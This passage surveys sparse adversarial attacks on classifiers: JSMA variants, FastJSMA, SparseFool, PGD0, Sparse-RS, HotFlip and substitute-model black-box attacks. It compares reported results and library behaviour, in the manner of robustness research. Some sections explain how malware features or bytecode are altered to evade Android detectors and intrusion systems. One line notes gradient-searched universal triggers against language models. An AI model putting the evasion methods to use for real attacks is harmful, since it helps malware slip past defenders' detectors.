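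Wiyatno and Xu tested the variants on networks distilled at temperature 1, which are about as easy to attack as ordinary ones. The table gives the average number of changes. The targeted and non-targeted attacks brightened pixels. The average for the targeted attack includes only the wrong class that took the fewest rounds. Each of these attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of images.

| Attack | Outputs | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
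|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, easiest class | Probabilities | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Non-targeted | Probabilities | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Maximal | Probabilities | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Targeted, easiest class | Logits | 52.0 | 45.1 | 42.2 |
| Non-targeted | Logits | 20.0 | 19.6 | 22.6 |
| Maximal | Logits | 15.3 | 22.0 | 25.7 |

When the attacks used output probabilities, the non-targeted attack needed one to three more changes than the targeted one. Wiyatno and Xu call this a minor inefficiency, but the non-targeted attack also saves most of the computation, because it runs once per image while the targeted figures come from nine runs.

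With logits, dropping the target class more than halved the number of changes on MNIST. This is likely because the leading class makes up the whole of $\alpha$ in the non-targeted attack, so every pair the attack chooses lowers that class's logit. In the targeted attack, the leading class is only one of nine terms in $\beta$, and a pixel can score well without lowering the logit that the target has to overtake.

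The maximal attack did best only on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the targeted attack on probabilities changed fewer pixels, even though the maximal attack could choose from all of the targeted attack's moves and many more. A greedy search with more options takes a higher-scoring step each time, but it doesn't necessarily need fewer steps. The maximal attack may also push the image toward one wrong class in one round and a different one in the next, which wastes some of its changes.

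Both variants keep the product score and the pair search, and they still move both pixels in a pair in the same direction. Neither can target a chosen class. They also still have the rounding problem. On networks distilled at temperature 100, the non-targeted and maximal attacks succeeded on at most 5% of images when they used probabilities and on at least 99.6% when they used logits. On MNIST, even the maximal attack needed 14.1 changes, well above the 8.5 that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed for the easiest class on a network with the same design.

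### Weighting each class by its probability

Combey and colleagues went back to the targeted attack and its habit of counting all rivals equally. Their weighted JSMA starts from the derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability:

$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = (1 - F_t)\,A_i - B_i, \qquad A_i = \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad B_i = \sum_{k \neq t} F_k\,\frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

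The derivative is large when $A_i$ is large and positive and $B_i$ is large and negative, so they use these two quantities in the JSMA's formula:

$$S^W(x,t)[i] = \begin{cases} A_i\,|B_i| & \text{if } A_i > 0 \text{ and } B_i < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This map differs from the original only in the factor $F_k$ in front of each rival's derivative. For pairs, the attack sums $A$ and $B$ separately over the two pixels before applying the tests. When the network is confident, one class has nearly all the probability, so $B_i$ is nearly equal to the derivative of that class's logit, and the attack looks for pixels that raise the target and lower the current winner.

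The weights correct both kinds of error described earlier. A class with negligible probability has a weight close to zero, so it can no longer cause the map to reject a useful pixel. Any pixel that passes both tests raises the target's probability to first order, because both terms of the derivative are positive. In the earlier three-class example, the original map accepted a harmful pixel. The weighted map rejects it because $B = 0.98 \times 3 - 0.01 \times 5 = 2.89$ is positive.

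The tests can still be too strict. On the four-pixel classifier, brightening pixel 4 raises the target's logit by 0.5 and the leading class's by 0.2. Here $B$ is 0.14, so the weighted map gives the pixel a score of zero, although brightening it would increase the target's probability. The product also still favours pixels whose two effects are similar in size.

An attacker could avoid both problems by ranking pixels by $(1 - F_t)A_i - B_i$. Within a round, this gives the same order as the derivative of the target's probability, so it is the JSMA on probabilities, which needs no pairs. Combey and colleagues compared their targeted attacks only with the JSMA on logits, so their results show that the weights improve the logit version, but not that the weighted map is better than switching to probabilities. The two earlier studies don't settle this either, because the probability version performed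 so differently in them on CIFAR-10.

### Allowing for the room left to change

Their second variant, Taylor JSMA, also accounts for how far each pixel can still move. With $r_i = 1 - x_i$ for the room left to brighten pixel $i$, it uses

$$\alpha_i = r_i A_i, \qquad \beta_i = r_i B_i, \qquad S^T(x,t)[i] = \alpha_i\,|\beta_i| = r_i^2\,A_i\,|B_i|$$

under the same two conditions. The name comes from the products of slope and distance, which are the first-order terms of a Taylor series. A pixel at 0.9 now scores a hundredth of what a black pixel with the same derivatives scores. The square doesn't penalise it too heavily, because the derivatives enter the score twice as well. Ranking by $S^T$ is the same as ranking by $r_i\sqrt{A_i|B_i|}$, which resembles the best linear rule of slope times room.

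Combey and colleagues attacked every correctly classified test image, aiming for each of the nine wrong classes, with at most 112 changes:

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST changes | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA on logits | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 |
| Weighted | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 |
| Taylor | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 |

The weights account for most of the improvement. They cut the failures on MNIST from nearly 13% of attempts to 3%. The averages understate the gain because they cover only successful attempts, and the better attacks succeeded on harder combinations where the JSMA failed. The original JSMA still needed fewer changes on some MNIST images, but the new attacks needed fewer than 10 extra changes on average in those cases. On images where the original needed more changes, it needed more than 17 extra on average.

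Accounting for how much room each pixel has left to change reduced the number of changes by another 2.6 on MNIST and 1.4 on CIFAR-10. One would expect a larger reduction on CIFAR-10, since photographs have many intermediate pixel values and digits have few. Perhaps the few grey pixels in a digit matter disproportionately because they lie along the edges of strokes, where an attack that adds ink is likely to pick pixels first.

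Images from the stronger attacks were not clearly better for retraining a network to resist attack. When Combey and colleagues retrained the MNIST network on images from the weighted attack, that attack still succeeded on 90.05% of attempts. It succeeded on 84.79% of attempts against a network retrained on ordinary JSMA images. They trained only one network of each kind, so the difference may be due to chance.

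### How much time the repairs save

When images are attacked one at a time, the weighted and Taylor attacks are faster than the JSMA because they need fewer rounds. Each round takes about as long as a JSMA round, since the extra multiplications are trivial. On 1,000 MNIST digits with nine targets each, the JSMA took 3,964 seconds, the weighted attack 3,092 and the Taylor attack 2,797. When the program processed 1,000 images together, all three took about 250 seconds, because a batch runs until its slowest image is finished.

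The speed gap is much wider with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Combey and colleagues ran it on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, where it reached its target 99.89% of the time with 25 changes on average. It took more than an hour and a half to produce the nine adversarial images for one photograph. The weighted and Taylor attacks needed 50% more changes but took only 100 seconds, at least 54 times faster, or 25 seconds when they processed the nine targets together.

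Carlini and Wagner estimated that their L0 attack is 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised JSMA, and that no attack takes longer than a few minutes. Combey's figure comes to about ten minutes per target. Hardware, settings and code quality all affect such ratios, and Carlini and Wagner refused to publish exact times because they considered an unfair comparison worse than none. The factor of 54 is good evidence that the greedy attacks are much faster, but the exact ratio could change with a different setup.

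Combey and colleagues also added their weights to the non-targeted and maximal attacks and tested these on photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. These are the results for 1,000 images:

| Attack | Success rate | Changes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.7 | 3,604 |
| Non-targeted, weighted | 95.31% | 17.6 | 760 |
| Non-targeted, Taylor | 96.87% | 15.9 | 660 |
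| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 19.0 | 7,470 |
| Maximal, weighted | 99.37% | 15.5 | 6,302 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0, non-targeted | 97.81% | 13.6 | 260,751 |

Without a fixed target, the greedy attacks come close to the Carlini-Wagner attack. The weighted maximal attack succeeded more often than Carlini-Wagner, needed only two more changes, and took a fortieth of the time. The non-targeted Taylor attack was almost 400 times faster.

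The speedup over the plain non-targeted JSMA is harder to believe. If every failed attempt used all 56 rounds, the plain attack needed about 14 rounds per image and the weighted one 11. That would make the weighted attack 1.3 times faster, but the measured ratio is 4.7. Combey and colleagues had to write their own code for Wiyatno and Xu's attacks because none was available, so part of the difference may come from the implementations.

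The ranking changed when the attacker couldn't inspect the target network. The attacker trained a substitute, used it to change exactly 5% of the colour values in each image, and submitted the altered images to the target. The non-targeted Taylor attack fooled the target 77% to 78% of the time and the plain non-targeted JSMA 72% to 76%, depending on whether they used probabilities or logits. The maximal attacks, which had the highest success rates among the greedy methods on a known network, succeeded only 68% to 73% of the time.

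The 2020 paper also defines a maximal Taylor attack, which has to use $1 - x_i$ as the room for brightening a pixel and $x_i$ as the room for darkening it. Combey and colleagues didn't test this attack because they wanted to keep the paper and the code simple. They also acknowledge that their attacks don't scale to large images, since the attacks still search over pairs of pixels.

### A faster map for large images

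Gao and colleagues removed the pair search in 2025. Their non-targeted FastJSMA replaces the full Jacobian with the gradients of two losses. The first loss lowers the current class and can also raise a single alternative class, while the second lowers the current class and raises all the others. The attack scales both gradients to a comparable size, multiplies the one for the current class by the number of classes, and adds them to get a single score per pixel. It tries the most likely alternative classes in turn, up to roughly the square root of the total number of classes, and stops at the first that works.

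On CIFAR-10, with 8 changed pixels, FastJSMA fooled the network on 43.98% of images and took 0.34 milliseconds per image. The non-targeted JSMA fooled it on 43.79% in 11.8 milliseconds, and the weighted JSMA on 51.56% in 8.6 milliseconds. FastJSMA also ran on ImageNet, where the other two ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. It fooled the network on 54.89% of photographs by changing 196 pixels, or 0.4% of the image, compared with 2.97% for changing random pixels.

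FastJSMA's time per CIFAR-10 image hardly rose when the pixel budget went from 2 to 50. An attack that recomputed its gradients after each change would have taken many times longer, so FastJSMA probably picks all its pixels from one set of gradients. If so, it drops the JSMA's repeated recalculation as well as its pixel pairs. Its results on ImageNet are correspondingly modest. On a different ImageNet network, the Carlini-Wagner attack had succeeded every time with an average of 48 pixels, though it took far longer.

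### What attack libraries actually run

Most people who use the JSMA run someone else's code, and the libraries differ from the paper and from one another. Besides CleverHans and Torchattacks, a widely used version comes from AdverTorch, a PyTorch library by the Royal Bank of Canada:

| | CleverHans | Torchattacks | AdverTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs it differentiates | Logits | Logits | Whatever the user's model returns |
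| Default limit on changed features | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Features already at the end of their range | Removes them first | Removes them first | Keeps them |
| Response when no pair passes the tests | Changes the first feature | Changes the first feature | Leaves the image alone |

Like CleverHans, the other two let the attack change each feature only once, even with a small step. The choice between logits and probabilities can determine whether the attack works. In AdverTorch, adding a softmax to the end of the model switches the attack from one version of the JSMA to the other without warning.

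The last row of the table is a side effect of how the programs search. When no pair passes, every score is zero, and the function that finds the maximum normally returns the first entry, which corresponds to the top left corner of the image. CleverHans and Torchattacks then brighten that corner. Once the corner is white, the image and its scores stop changing, and the attack makes no progress until it reaches its limit. AdverTorch checks whether a valid pair exists, but has a setting that turns the check off to match CleverHans's results.

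Torchattacks also has a problem with classifiers that have more than ten classes. If the user doesn't specify a target, it adds one to the image's label and keeps only the last digit, so the target is always between 0 and 9. On an ImageNet classifier, for example, an image of class 57 gets class 8 as its target. CleverHans instead picks a random wrong class.

Like the toolbox that HIT1180300227 asked about, the library *Adversarial Machine Learning* departs from the original map altogether. It is based on a 2022 paper by Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, and splits eight well-known attacks into interchangeable parts, from which users can build 432 different attacks. It divides the JSMA into a map, which scores features by how far they move an input away from its label and towards other classes, and a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring feature at each step. This version therefore has no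 target class and doesn't select features in pairs, although McDaniel, who helped to invent the original, co-wrote the paper.

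## Malware, text and other data where few features can change

Every pixel in an image can be changed slightly, but many other kinds of data don't allow such small changes. An Android app either requests access to the camera or it doesn't, and each position in a sentence holds one whole word. Papernot and colleagues believed that changing fewer features would make attacks much easier on data such as malware executables, which are harder to alter than images.

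When every feature is 0 or 1, switching $k$ features gives a change with L0 and L1 sizes of $k$ and an L2 size of $\sqrt{k}$, so limiting any of these three sizes limits the number of features switched. The L-infinity size is 1 however many features are switched, so a limit below 1 rules out every change and a limit of 1 allows all of them at once.

### Adding features to Android malware

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues adapted the JSMA to Android apps in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016). They trained networks on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. Each app has 545,333 on-or-off features, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. On average, 62 of these are on in a malicious app.

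The altered malware still has to work, so the attack only adds features, since removing one could break the program. It adds only features from the manifest, the file where an app declares its permissions and components, because an extra line there doesn't interfere with the code. About 234,000 features qualify, and the attack may add at most 20. Adding all 20 brings a malicious app of average size to 82 features, just below the 83 that mark the top quarter of malicious apps.

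In each round, the attack computes the derivative of the "benign" probability with respect to every permitted feature that the app lacks. It adds the feature with the largest derivative and computes the derivatives again. It stops when the network classifies the app as benign, when it reaches the limit, or when no derivative is positive. Because it uses probabilities, it needs neither a saliency map nor pairs of features. Grosse and colleagues would have preferred smaller steps, since the gradient can change as a feature goes from 0 to 1, but the features are binary.

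The paper tests the attack on 35 networks with different shapes and different shares of malware in their training data. Depending on the network, the attack hid between 35.31% and 84.05% of the malicious apps that the network had originally detected, adding 10.5 to 17.8 features on average. The paper's text gives 50% as the lowest rate, but its table lists three networks with lower rates.

A revised version, *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), concentrates on three networks, each with two layers of 200 neurons. The attack fooled them 63% to 69% of the time and used only 89 of the manifest features across all three. On two of them, it added the permission to change audio settings to more than 80% of the malware samples, a pattern a defender could look for.

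### Defences for the malware detector

Grosse and colleagues first tried training the network on fewer features, hoping to leave an attacker fewer options, but this usually made the network easier to fool. With fewer features, each one has more influence on the result. When they trained only on manifest features, the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to 99%, which is unsurprising because the attacker could add any feature the network still used. Keeping the features most closely related to the malware label didn't help reliably either.

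Defensive distillation lowered the attack's success rate to 38.5% in the best case, but the distilled networks also missed more unaltered malware. The networks were distilled at a temperature of 10 because higher temperatures reduced accuracy. As published, the attack uses derivatives of the network's output probabilities and stops when none is positive, so some of the drop in success may have come from derivatives rounding to zero, as they did on distilled image classifiers. Running the attack on logits instead would have tested this.

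The third defence was to train the network further on 20, 100 or 250 altered malware samples. For one network, 100 samples reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%, but 250 raised it to 79%. The six-point reduction is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between networks, because in the main results an undefended network with the same design and the same share of malware in training had a rate of 63.08%.

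### From a feature vector to a working program

The attack outputs a list of features, which a malware author must then turn into an app. This is difficult because the function that turns a program into a feature vector usually has no inverse and no derivative, as Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues explain in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Many programs can share one vector, some vectors correspond to no program, and the gradient can't be carried back from the features to the code.

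One edit can also switch on several features at once. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended ones side-effect features. Grosse and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing features that each take one extra line, but they also suggested scoring whole edits. For an edit $T$ that changes feature $i$ by $\Delta_i$, the score is

$$\text{score}(T) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F_{\text{benign}}}{\partial x_i}\,\Delta_i$$

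If an edit adds one feature with a derivative of 3 and two with derivatives of −2 each, its score is −1, so the attacker should skip it even though the first feature looks useful on its own. The JSMA's pair search also sums derivatives, but it can combine any two features.

Pierazzi and colleagues set four requirements for a realistic attack. A program must be able to make the edits automatically, the malware must behave as before, the result must look plausible to a person inspecting it, and the changes must survive preprocessing. They accept that the manifest additions preserve the malware's behaviour, but point out that a defender can detect and discard permissions the code never uses.

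Their own attack transplants code between apps. In tests on 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, it evaded both the original DREBIN classifier and a hardened version, taking a few minutes per app on average. They also found that limiting the number of changed features matters less for attacks on real programs. A single piece of transplanted code can add many features, so the number of features changed is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

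The attack in *Android HIV* (2018) changes an app's bytecode instead of its manifest. It reduced the detection rate of MaMaDroid, a detector that analyses an app's behaviour, from 96% to 0%. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) describes another option, which is to insert bytes that have no effect when the program runs.

### Network traffic and industrial data

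Network intrusion detectors classify connections from features such as duration, protocol and number of bytes sent. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran the JSMA and six other attacks on malicious connections from NSL-KDD, a standard dataset. They then discarded every altered record that was invalid. On-or-off features had to be 0 or 1 after rounding, each record needed exactly one protocol, and the service and status flag had to be possible for that protocol. Depending on the attack, up to 80.3% of the altered records broke these rules.

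They computed the attacks on a simple neural network and tried the results on other classifiers. The table gives the "severity" score, which is higher when an attack does more damage, for all examples and for the valid ones only:

| Target | JSMA, all | JSMA, valid | FGSM, all | FGSM, valid | Carlini-Wagner, all | Carlini-Wagner, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.3 | 25.6 | 36.1 | 1.6 | 35.8 | 25.6 |
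| Decision tree | 37.0 | 23.3 | 32.6 | 2.3 | 32.8 | 23.3 |
| Random forest | 41.6 | 4.3 | 42.1 | 4.2 | 39.2 | 31.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.4 | 44.1 | 35.8 | 0.8 | 35.3 | 25.8 |
| Convolutional network | 23.8 | 10.0 | 23.2 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 1.9 |

FGSM changes every feature and loses nearly all its effect. Grini and colleagues consider the JSMA the most practical of the seven attacks because it changes few features, although the Carlini-Wagner attack produced the fewest invalid examples. The scores need some caution, because the JSMA's score against nearest neighbours rises after examples are discarded. Discarding examples can't create new successes, so the second score covers only those that were left, which may be few. The paper also doesn't explain why two attacks have identical scores against two of the classifiers.

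The printed filter checks protocols and on-or-off values, but not whether continuous features such as duration and byte counts are consistent with each other, or whether the altered connection would still do harm. It also runs only after the attack has finished. The original JSMA, when set to increase features, can't change a connection from TCP to UDP, because that requires switching one feature off and another on. It can only switch UDP on while TCP stays on, which makes the record invalid.

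Other recent papers find similar gaps. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) finds it unclear how an earlier JSMA test on an intrusion detector kept the altered traffic valid, and how another test, which built network constraints into the JSMA, enforced them. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises an attack based on JSMA examples for ignoring mathematical relations between features. If an attacker changes a connection's duration, for example, its bytes per second must change too. The paper's own attack, which isn't the JSMA, recalculates such features.

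Industrial data also have physical constraints. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) applies the JSMA to sensor and actuator readings from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. A tank can't keep filling when its inlet is closed, so an altered record can be impossible even if every reading is within its normal range. *NetDiffuser* (2026) enforces constraints on network traffic, but creates its examples with a diffusion model, a type of generative network.

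### Swapping words and characters

Each character or word in a text is one choice from a fixed set, like a connection's protocol. A one-hot vector represents that choice as a list with one entry for each possibility, where one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Most networks then convert each word into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers for which the network can compute gradients.

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) extended the JSMA's derivative calculation to recurrent networks, which the original attack excluded. A recurrent network contains loops because it reuses the same neurons at every step of a sequence. Writing out a separate copy of the neurons for each step removes the loops, and the chain rule then works as usual.

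One attack targeted a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and represents each word in a 10,000-word dictionary as an embedding of 128 numbers. For each word it replaces, the attack computes the derivative of the current class's output with respect to the word's embedding. This shows whether each of the 128 numbers should rise or fall to lower that output. The attack then picks the dictionary word whose embedding best matches these directions of change, ignoring the size of each change. It fooled the network on all 2,000 training reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, where the average review had 71.06 words. The network was 100% accurate on those reviews before the attack but only 78.21% accurate on new ones, on which the attack wasn't tested.

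Unlike the JSMA, this procedure uses the derivative only to choose the replacement word, not to rank the positions where a word could be replaced. The results are often ungrammatical. In one example, the attack changed a negative review's classification to positive by replacing "I" with "Excellent" at the start of "I wouldn't rent this one".

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, rank positions and replacements together. Swapping character $a$ for $b$ lowers one entry of the one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. To first order, the loss $J$ therefore changes by

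$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

If the derivative is 0.3 for the current character and 1.1 for its replacement, the estimated increase is 0.8. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible swap. Testing each swap directly in a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take 13,800 runs of the classifier.

The earlier method compares only signs, so it ignores the sizes of the gradient and the embedding change, which the same formula includes. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings and $g$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding, the estimate equals $(e_b - e_a) \cdot g$. Suppose $g$ is (5, 0.1) for an output that the attacker wants to lower. One word changes the embedding by (−0.01, −0.01), and another by (−1, 0.01). The sign rule prefers the first word because both parts of its change lower the output,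 but the second has about a hundred times the estimated effect.

HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as a series of swaps, because all later characters in the word shift. It also uses beam search, which here keeps ten promising sequences of changes at each step, while the JSMA keeps only one. On news articles in four categories, it fooled a character-level network on more than 90% of articles, even when a wrong answer counted only if the network was at least 90% confident in it. A greedy search did worse, especially when high confidence was required. When any confidence above 50% counted, HotFlip changed 4.18% of the characters on average. The changes reduced people's accuracy at naming the category only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

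Words are harder to swap without changing the meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes a review's sentiment, so the classifier should change its prediction. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required each replacement word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules, they found only 41 adversarial reviews with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly.

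Later attacks on language models also rank token changes by gradient. Some use this ranking to search for universal triggers, which work on many inputs and can transfer to other models (*Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, 2020).

### Copying a model the attacker can't see

A malware author usually can't read a commercial detector's weights. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* solves this by training a substitute on the target's answers. To choose informative queries, it uses Jacobian-based dataset augmentation:

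1. Collect a small set of inputs and ask the target to label them.
2. Train the substitute on these labels.
3. For each input, compute the gradient of the substitute's output for the class that the target assigned.
4. Move every feature by a small step $\lambda$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, and add the result to the set.
5. Ask the target to label the new inputs, and return to step 2.

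With $F$ for the substitute, $O(x)$ for the target's label and $S_\rho$ for the inputs in round $\rho$, the new set is

$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \left\{x + \lambda\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\right) : x \in S_\rho\right\}$$

The method uses only the signs of one row of the Jacobian for each input. The new inputs lie in directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them help correct the substitute's class boundaries, which matters more than its accuracy on ordinary data. As *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) explains, the attacker can then run either the JSMA or FGSM on the finished substitute.

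According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the method also works against non-differentiable targets, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, as long as the substitute can approximate them. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives success rates of 96.19% and 88.94% against models hosted by Amazon and Google.

The set doubles every round, so starting with 100 inputs and augmenting nine times takes 51,200 queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reduces the number of queries by adding only a fixed number of randomly chosen new inputs per round after the first few rounds. If the set doubles for three rounds and then grows by 400 in each of the other six, the total is 3,200.

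For malware, the augmentation step has the same problem as a gradient-sign attack. Moving an on-or-off feature by $\lambda$ gives a vector that no app has. A detector that accepts only files can't label a vector, so the attacker has to turn each query into a working program first.

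## Sparse attacks after greedy pixel picking

The JSMA's pair search and the repeated pruning of the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack are both slow on large photographs. From 2018 on, several groups found faster ways to fool image classifiers by changing only a few pixels. Some of their attacks change the pixels with the largest derivatives, some use the gradient to adjust a score for every pixel over many steps, and others don't use the gradient at all. Most of the results are for untargeted attacks, where any wrong class counts as a success. Later attacks have surpassed most of the results from before 2025.

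### Fewest pixels or a fixed budget

The JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest number of changes that fools the network. The result for each image is a number of pixels, and papers report the mean or median. Other attacks start with a pixel budget $k$ and try to raise the loss $J$ as far as they can within it:

$$\text{maximise } J(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_0 \leq k$$

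An attack with a fixed budget of $k$ pixels either succeeds or fails on each image. Papers report the success rate or the robust accuracy, which is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. A fixed-budget attack does not minimize the number of pixels it changes within that budget, so this number is not an estimate of the smallest change that would work.

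An invented example with three images shows how the choice of score can change the ranking of two attacks:

| | Pixels needed | Mean | Median | Success at k = 10 | Success at k = 20 | Success at k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2, 30, 31 | 21 | 30 | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Attack B | 18, 19, 200 | 79 | 19 | 0% | 67% | 67% |

Attack A is better by the mean and at budgets of 10 and 40, while attack B is better by the median and at a budget of 20.

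After one run of a fewest-pixel attack, one can compute the success rate for any budget of $k$ pixels by counting the images that needed at most $k$ changed pixels. This rate may understate what an attacker could do with $k$ pixels, since the attack wasn't optimized for that budget. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each budget.

Papers also differ in whether they count whole pixels or colour values, of which a pixel has three. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) treats these as two different problems whose results can't be compared directly. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 changes, its attack produced an error rate of 81.0% when it could change 24 pixels and 38.3% when it could change 24 colour values.

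### SparseFool: a flat approximation of the class boundary

Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, relied on earlier evidence that the boundary between two classes is nearly flat in the neighbourhood of an image. Their attack repeats three steps until the network's answer changes:

1. Run DeepFool, an older attack that looks for a small L2 change, to find a point $x_B$ just across the boundary.
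2. Compute the direction perpendicular to the boundary at that point, $w = \nabla Z_a(x_B) - \nabla Z_s(x_B)$, where $s$ is the original class and $a$ the new one.
3. Find the change with the smallest L1 size that reaches the flat surface $w \cdot (x - x_B) = 0$ and keeps every pixel value in its valid range.

The third step follows the best linear rule under an L1 limit. It picks the entry $d$ with the largest $|w_d|$ and moves it far enough to reach the surface on its own:

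$$r_d = \frac{|w \cdot (x - x_B)|}{|w_d|}\,\text{sign}(w_d)$$

If the entry reaches the end of its range first, it stays there and the next largest entry covers the remaining distance. On the four-pixel classifier from earlier sections, $w$ is (5, 2, −1.5, 0.3) and the gap is 1.5, so raising pixel 1 by 0.3 completes the attack. If the gap were 3, pixel 1 would reach full brightness after closing 2.5 of it, and pixel 2 would rise by 0.25 to close the rest.

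The attack has to keep pixel values within the valid range while it searches. A simpler L1 version of DeepFool fooled the ImageNet network VGG-16 on almost every photograph by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but many of the new values were outside that range. Clipping them to the range afterwards cut the success rate to 13%.

Real boundaries curve, so a change that reaches the flat surface may not fool the network. Modas and colleagues therefore aim past the boundary, at $x + \lambda(x_B - x)$ with $\lambda \geq 1$. With a larger $\lambda$, the attack takes fewer rounds but changes more pixels.

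The JSMA first computes derivatives at the original image, where the correct class may score far higher than the others. SparseFool computes them at the decision boundary, where the correct class and one other class have equal scores, and it considers only those two classes. It can also brighten some pixels and darken others, and it changes the last pixel only as much as necessary.

In 2018 SparseFool fooled each of four networks on all 4,000 ImageNet photographs. With no limit on the number of pixels it could change, it changed a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of them and took 5 to 10 seconds per photograph. On MNIST, Modas and colleagues measured a median of 1.66% of the pixels changed for SparseFool and 4.85% for the JSMA. The comparison put the JSMA at a disadvantage because it had to aim for a randomly chosen class, even though any wrong answer counted as a success.

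SparseFool can't easily be turned into a fixed-budget attack. *Sparse-PGD* reports that SparseFool's performance drops drastically if its changes are cut down to a set number of pixels.

### PGD₀: a step on every pixel, then a cut to k

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack for L-infinity and L2 limits. It repeatedly takes a gradient step and then moves the image back to the nearest one within the limit. In 2019, *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* adapted it to a pixel budget, under the name PGD₀:

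$$z = x^{(i)} + \eta\,\frac{\nabla J(x^{(i)})}{\|\nabla J(x^{(i)})\|_1}, \qquad x^{(i+1)} = P_k(z)$$

The first formula moves every pixel in proportion to its derivative. The projection $P_k$ then keeps the $k$ most important changes and restores all other pixels to their original values. To rank the changes, it clips each pixel's new value $z_i$ to the valid range, giving $z_i^*$, and computes

$$\phi_i = (z_i - x_i)^2 - (z_i - z_i^*)^2$$

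where $x_i$ is the original value. For colour images it adds up this quantity over the three channels.

Without clipping, the pixels that moved furthest rank highest. Clipping lowers the rank of a pixel with little room left to move, and the original JSMA map ignores how much room is left. Suppose a step would move one pixel from 0.5 to 0.9 and another from 0.9 to 1.3. Both changes are 0.4 before clipping, so the first pixel scores $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The second overshoots the maximum of 1 by 0.3, so it scores only $0.16 - 0.3^2 = 0.07$.

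PGD₀ recomputes the gradient at every step and can replace pixels it chose earlier, but the projection makes replacement difficult. After each step, it resets every pixel outside the best $k$ to its original value, while the chosen pixels keep building up their changes. This probably explains why *Sparse-PGD* finds PGD₀ so likely to get stuck.

In the 2019 paper that introduced PGD₀, the attack reduced an ordinary MNIST network's robust accuracy to 3.6% with a budget of 15 pixels, while SparseFool reduced it to 41.2%. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 10 pixels, PGD₀ reduced robust accuracy to 7.0% and SparseFool to 57.0%. SparseFool did better on the larger images of a simplified ImageNet with nine classes, where it succeeded on 49.4% of images with a budget of 100 pixels, compared with 39.3% for PGD₀.

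The same paper introduced CornerSearch, which tests pixel changes instead of predicting their effects. It sets each pixel to each of the eight extreme colours (every channel at 0 or 1) and runs the network each time. It then samples combinations of the changes that worked best alone. On CIFAR-10 it needed to change a median of 2 pixels, compared with 47 for the JSMA. Testing the single-pixel changes takes 8,192 runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 image and about 400,000 for a 224 by 224 pixel image.

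### Sparse-RS: random swaps without a gradient

Sparse-RS, short for sparse random search, avoids testing every pixel. It starts by changing $k$ random pixels to random extreme colours. In each step it picks a random subset $A$ of the changed pixels $M$ and an equally large random set $B$ of unchanged ones, and swaps them:

$$M' = (M \setminus A) \cup B, \qquad |A| = |B| = \alpha k$$

The pixels in $A$ return to their original colours, and those in $B$ get random extreme colours. The attack runs the network on the new image and keeps the swap only if the loss falls. For untargeted attacks, the loss is the margin between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit. The network misclassifies the image once this margin is negative. The fraction $\alpha$ shrinks during the search, so the swaps start large and become smaller.

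Sparse-RS tests each change on the real loss and can undo earlier choices. The JSMA does neither, and keeps every change even if it made the target class less likely. Sparse-RS wastes many steps because it has no information about which pixels are worth trying, but each step needs only one run of the network and no access to its weights.

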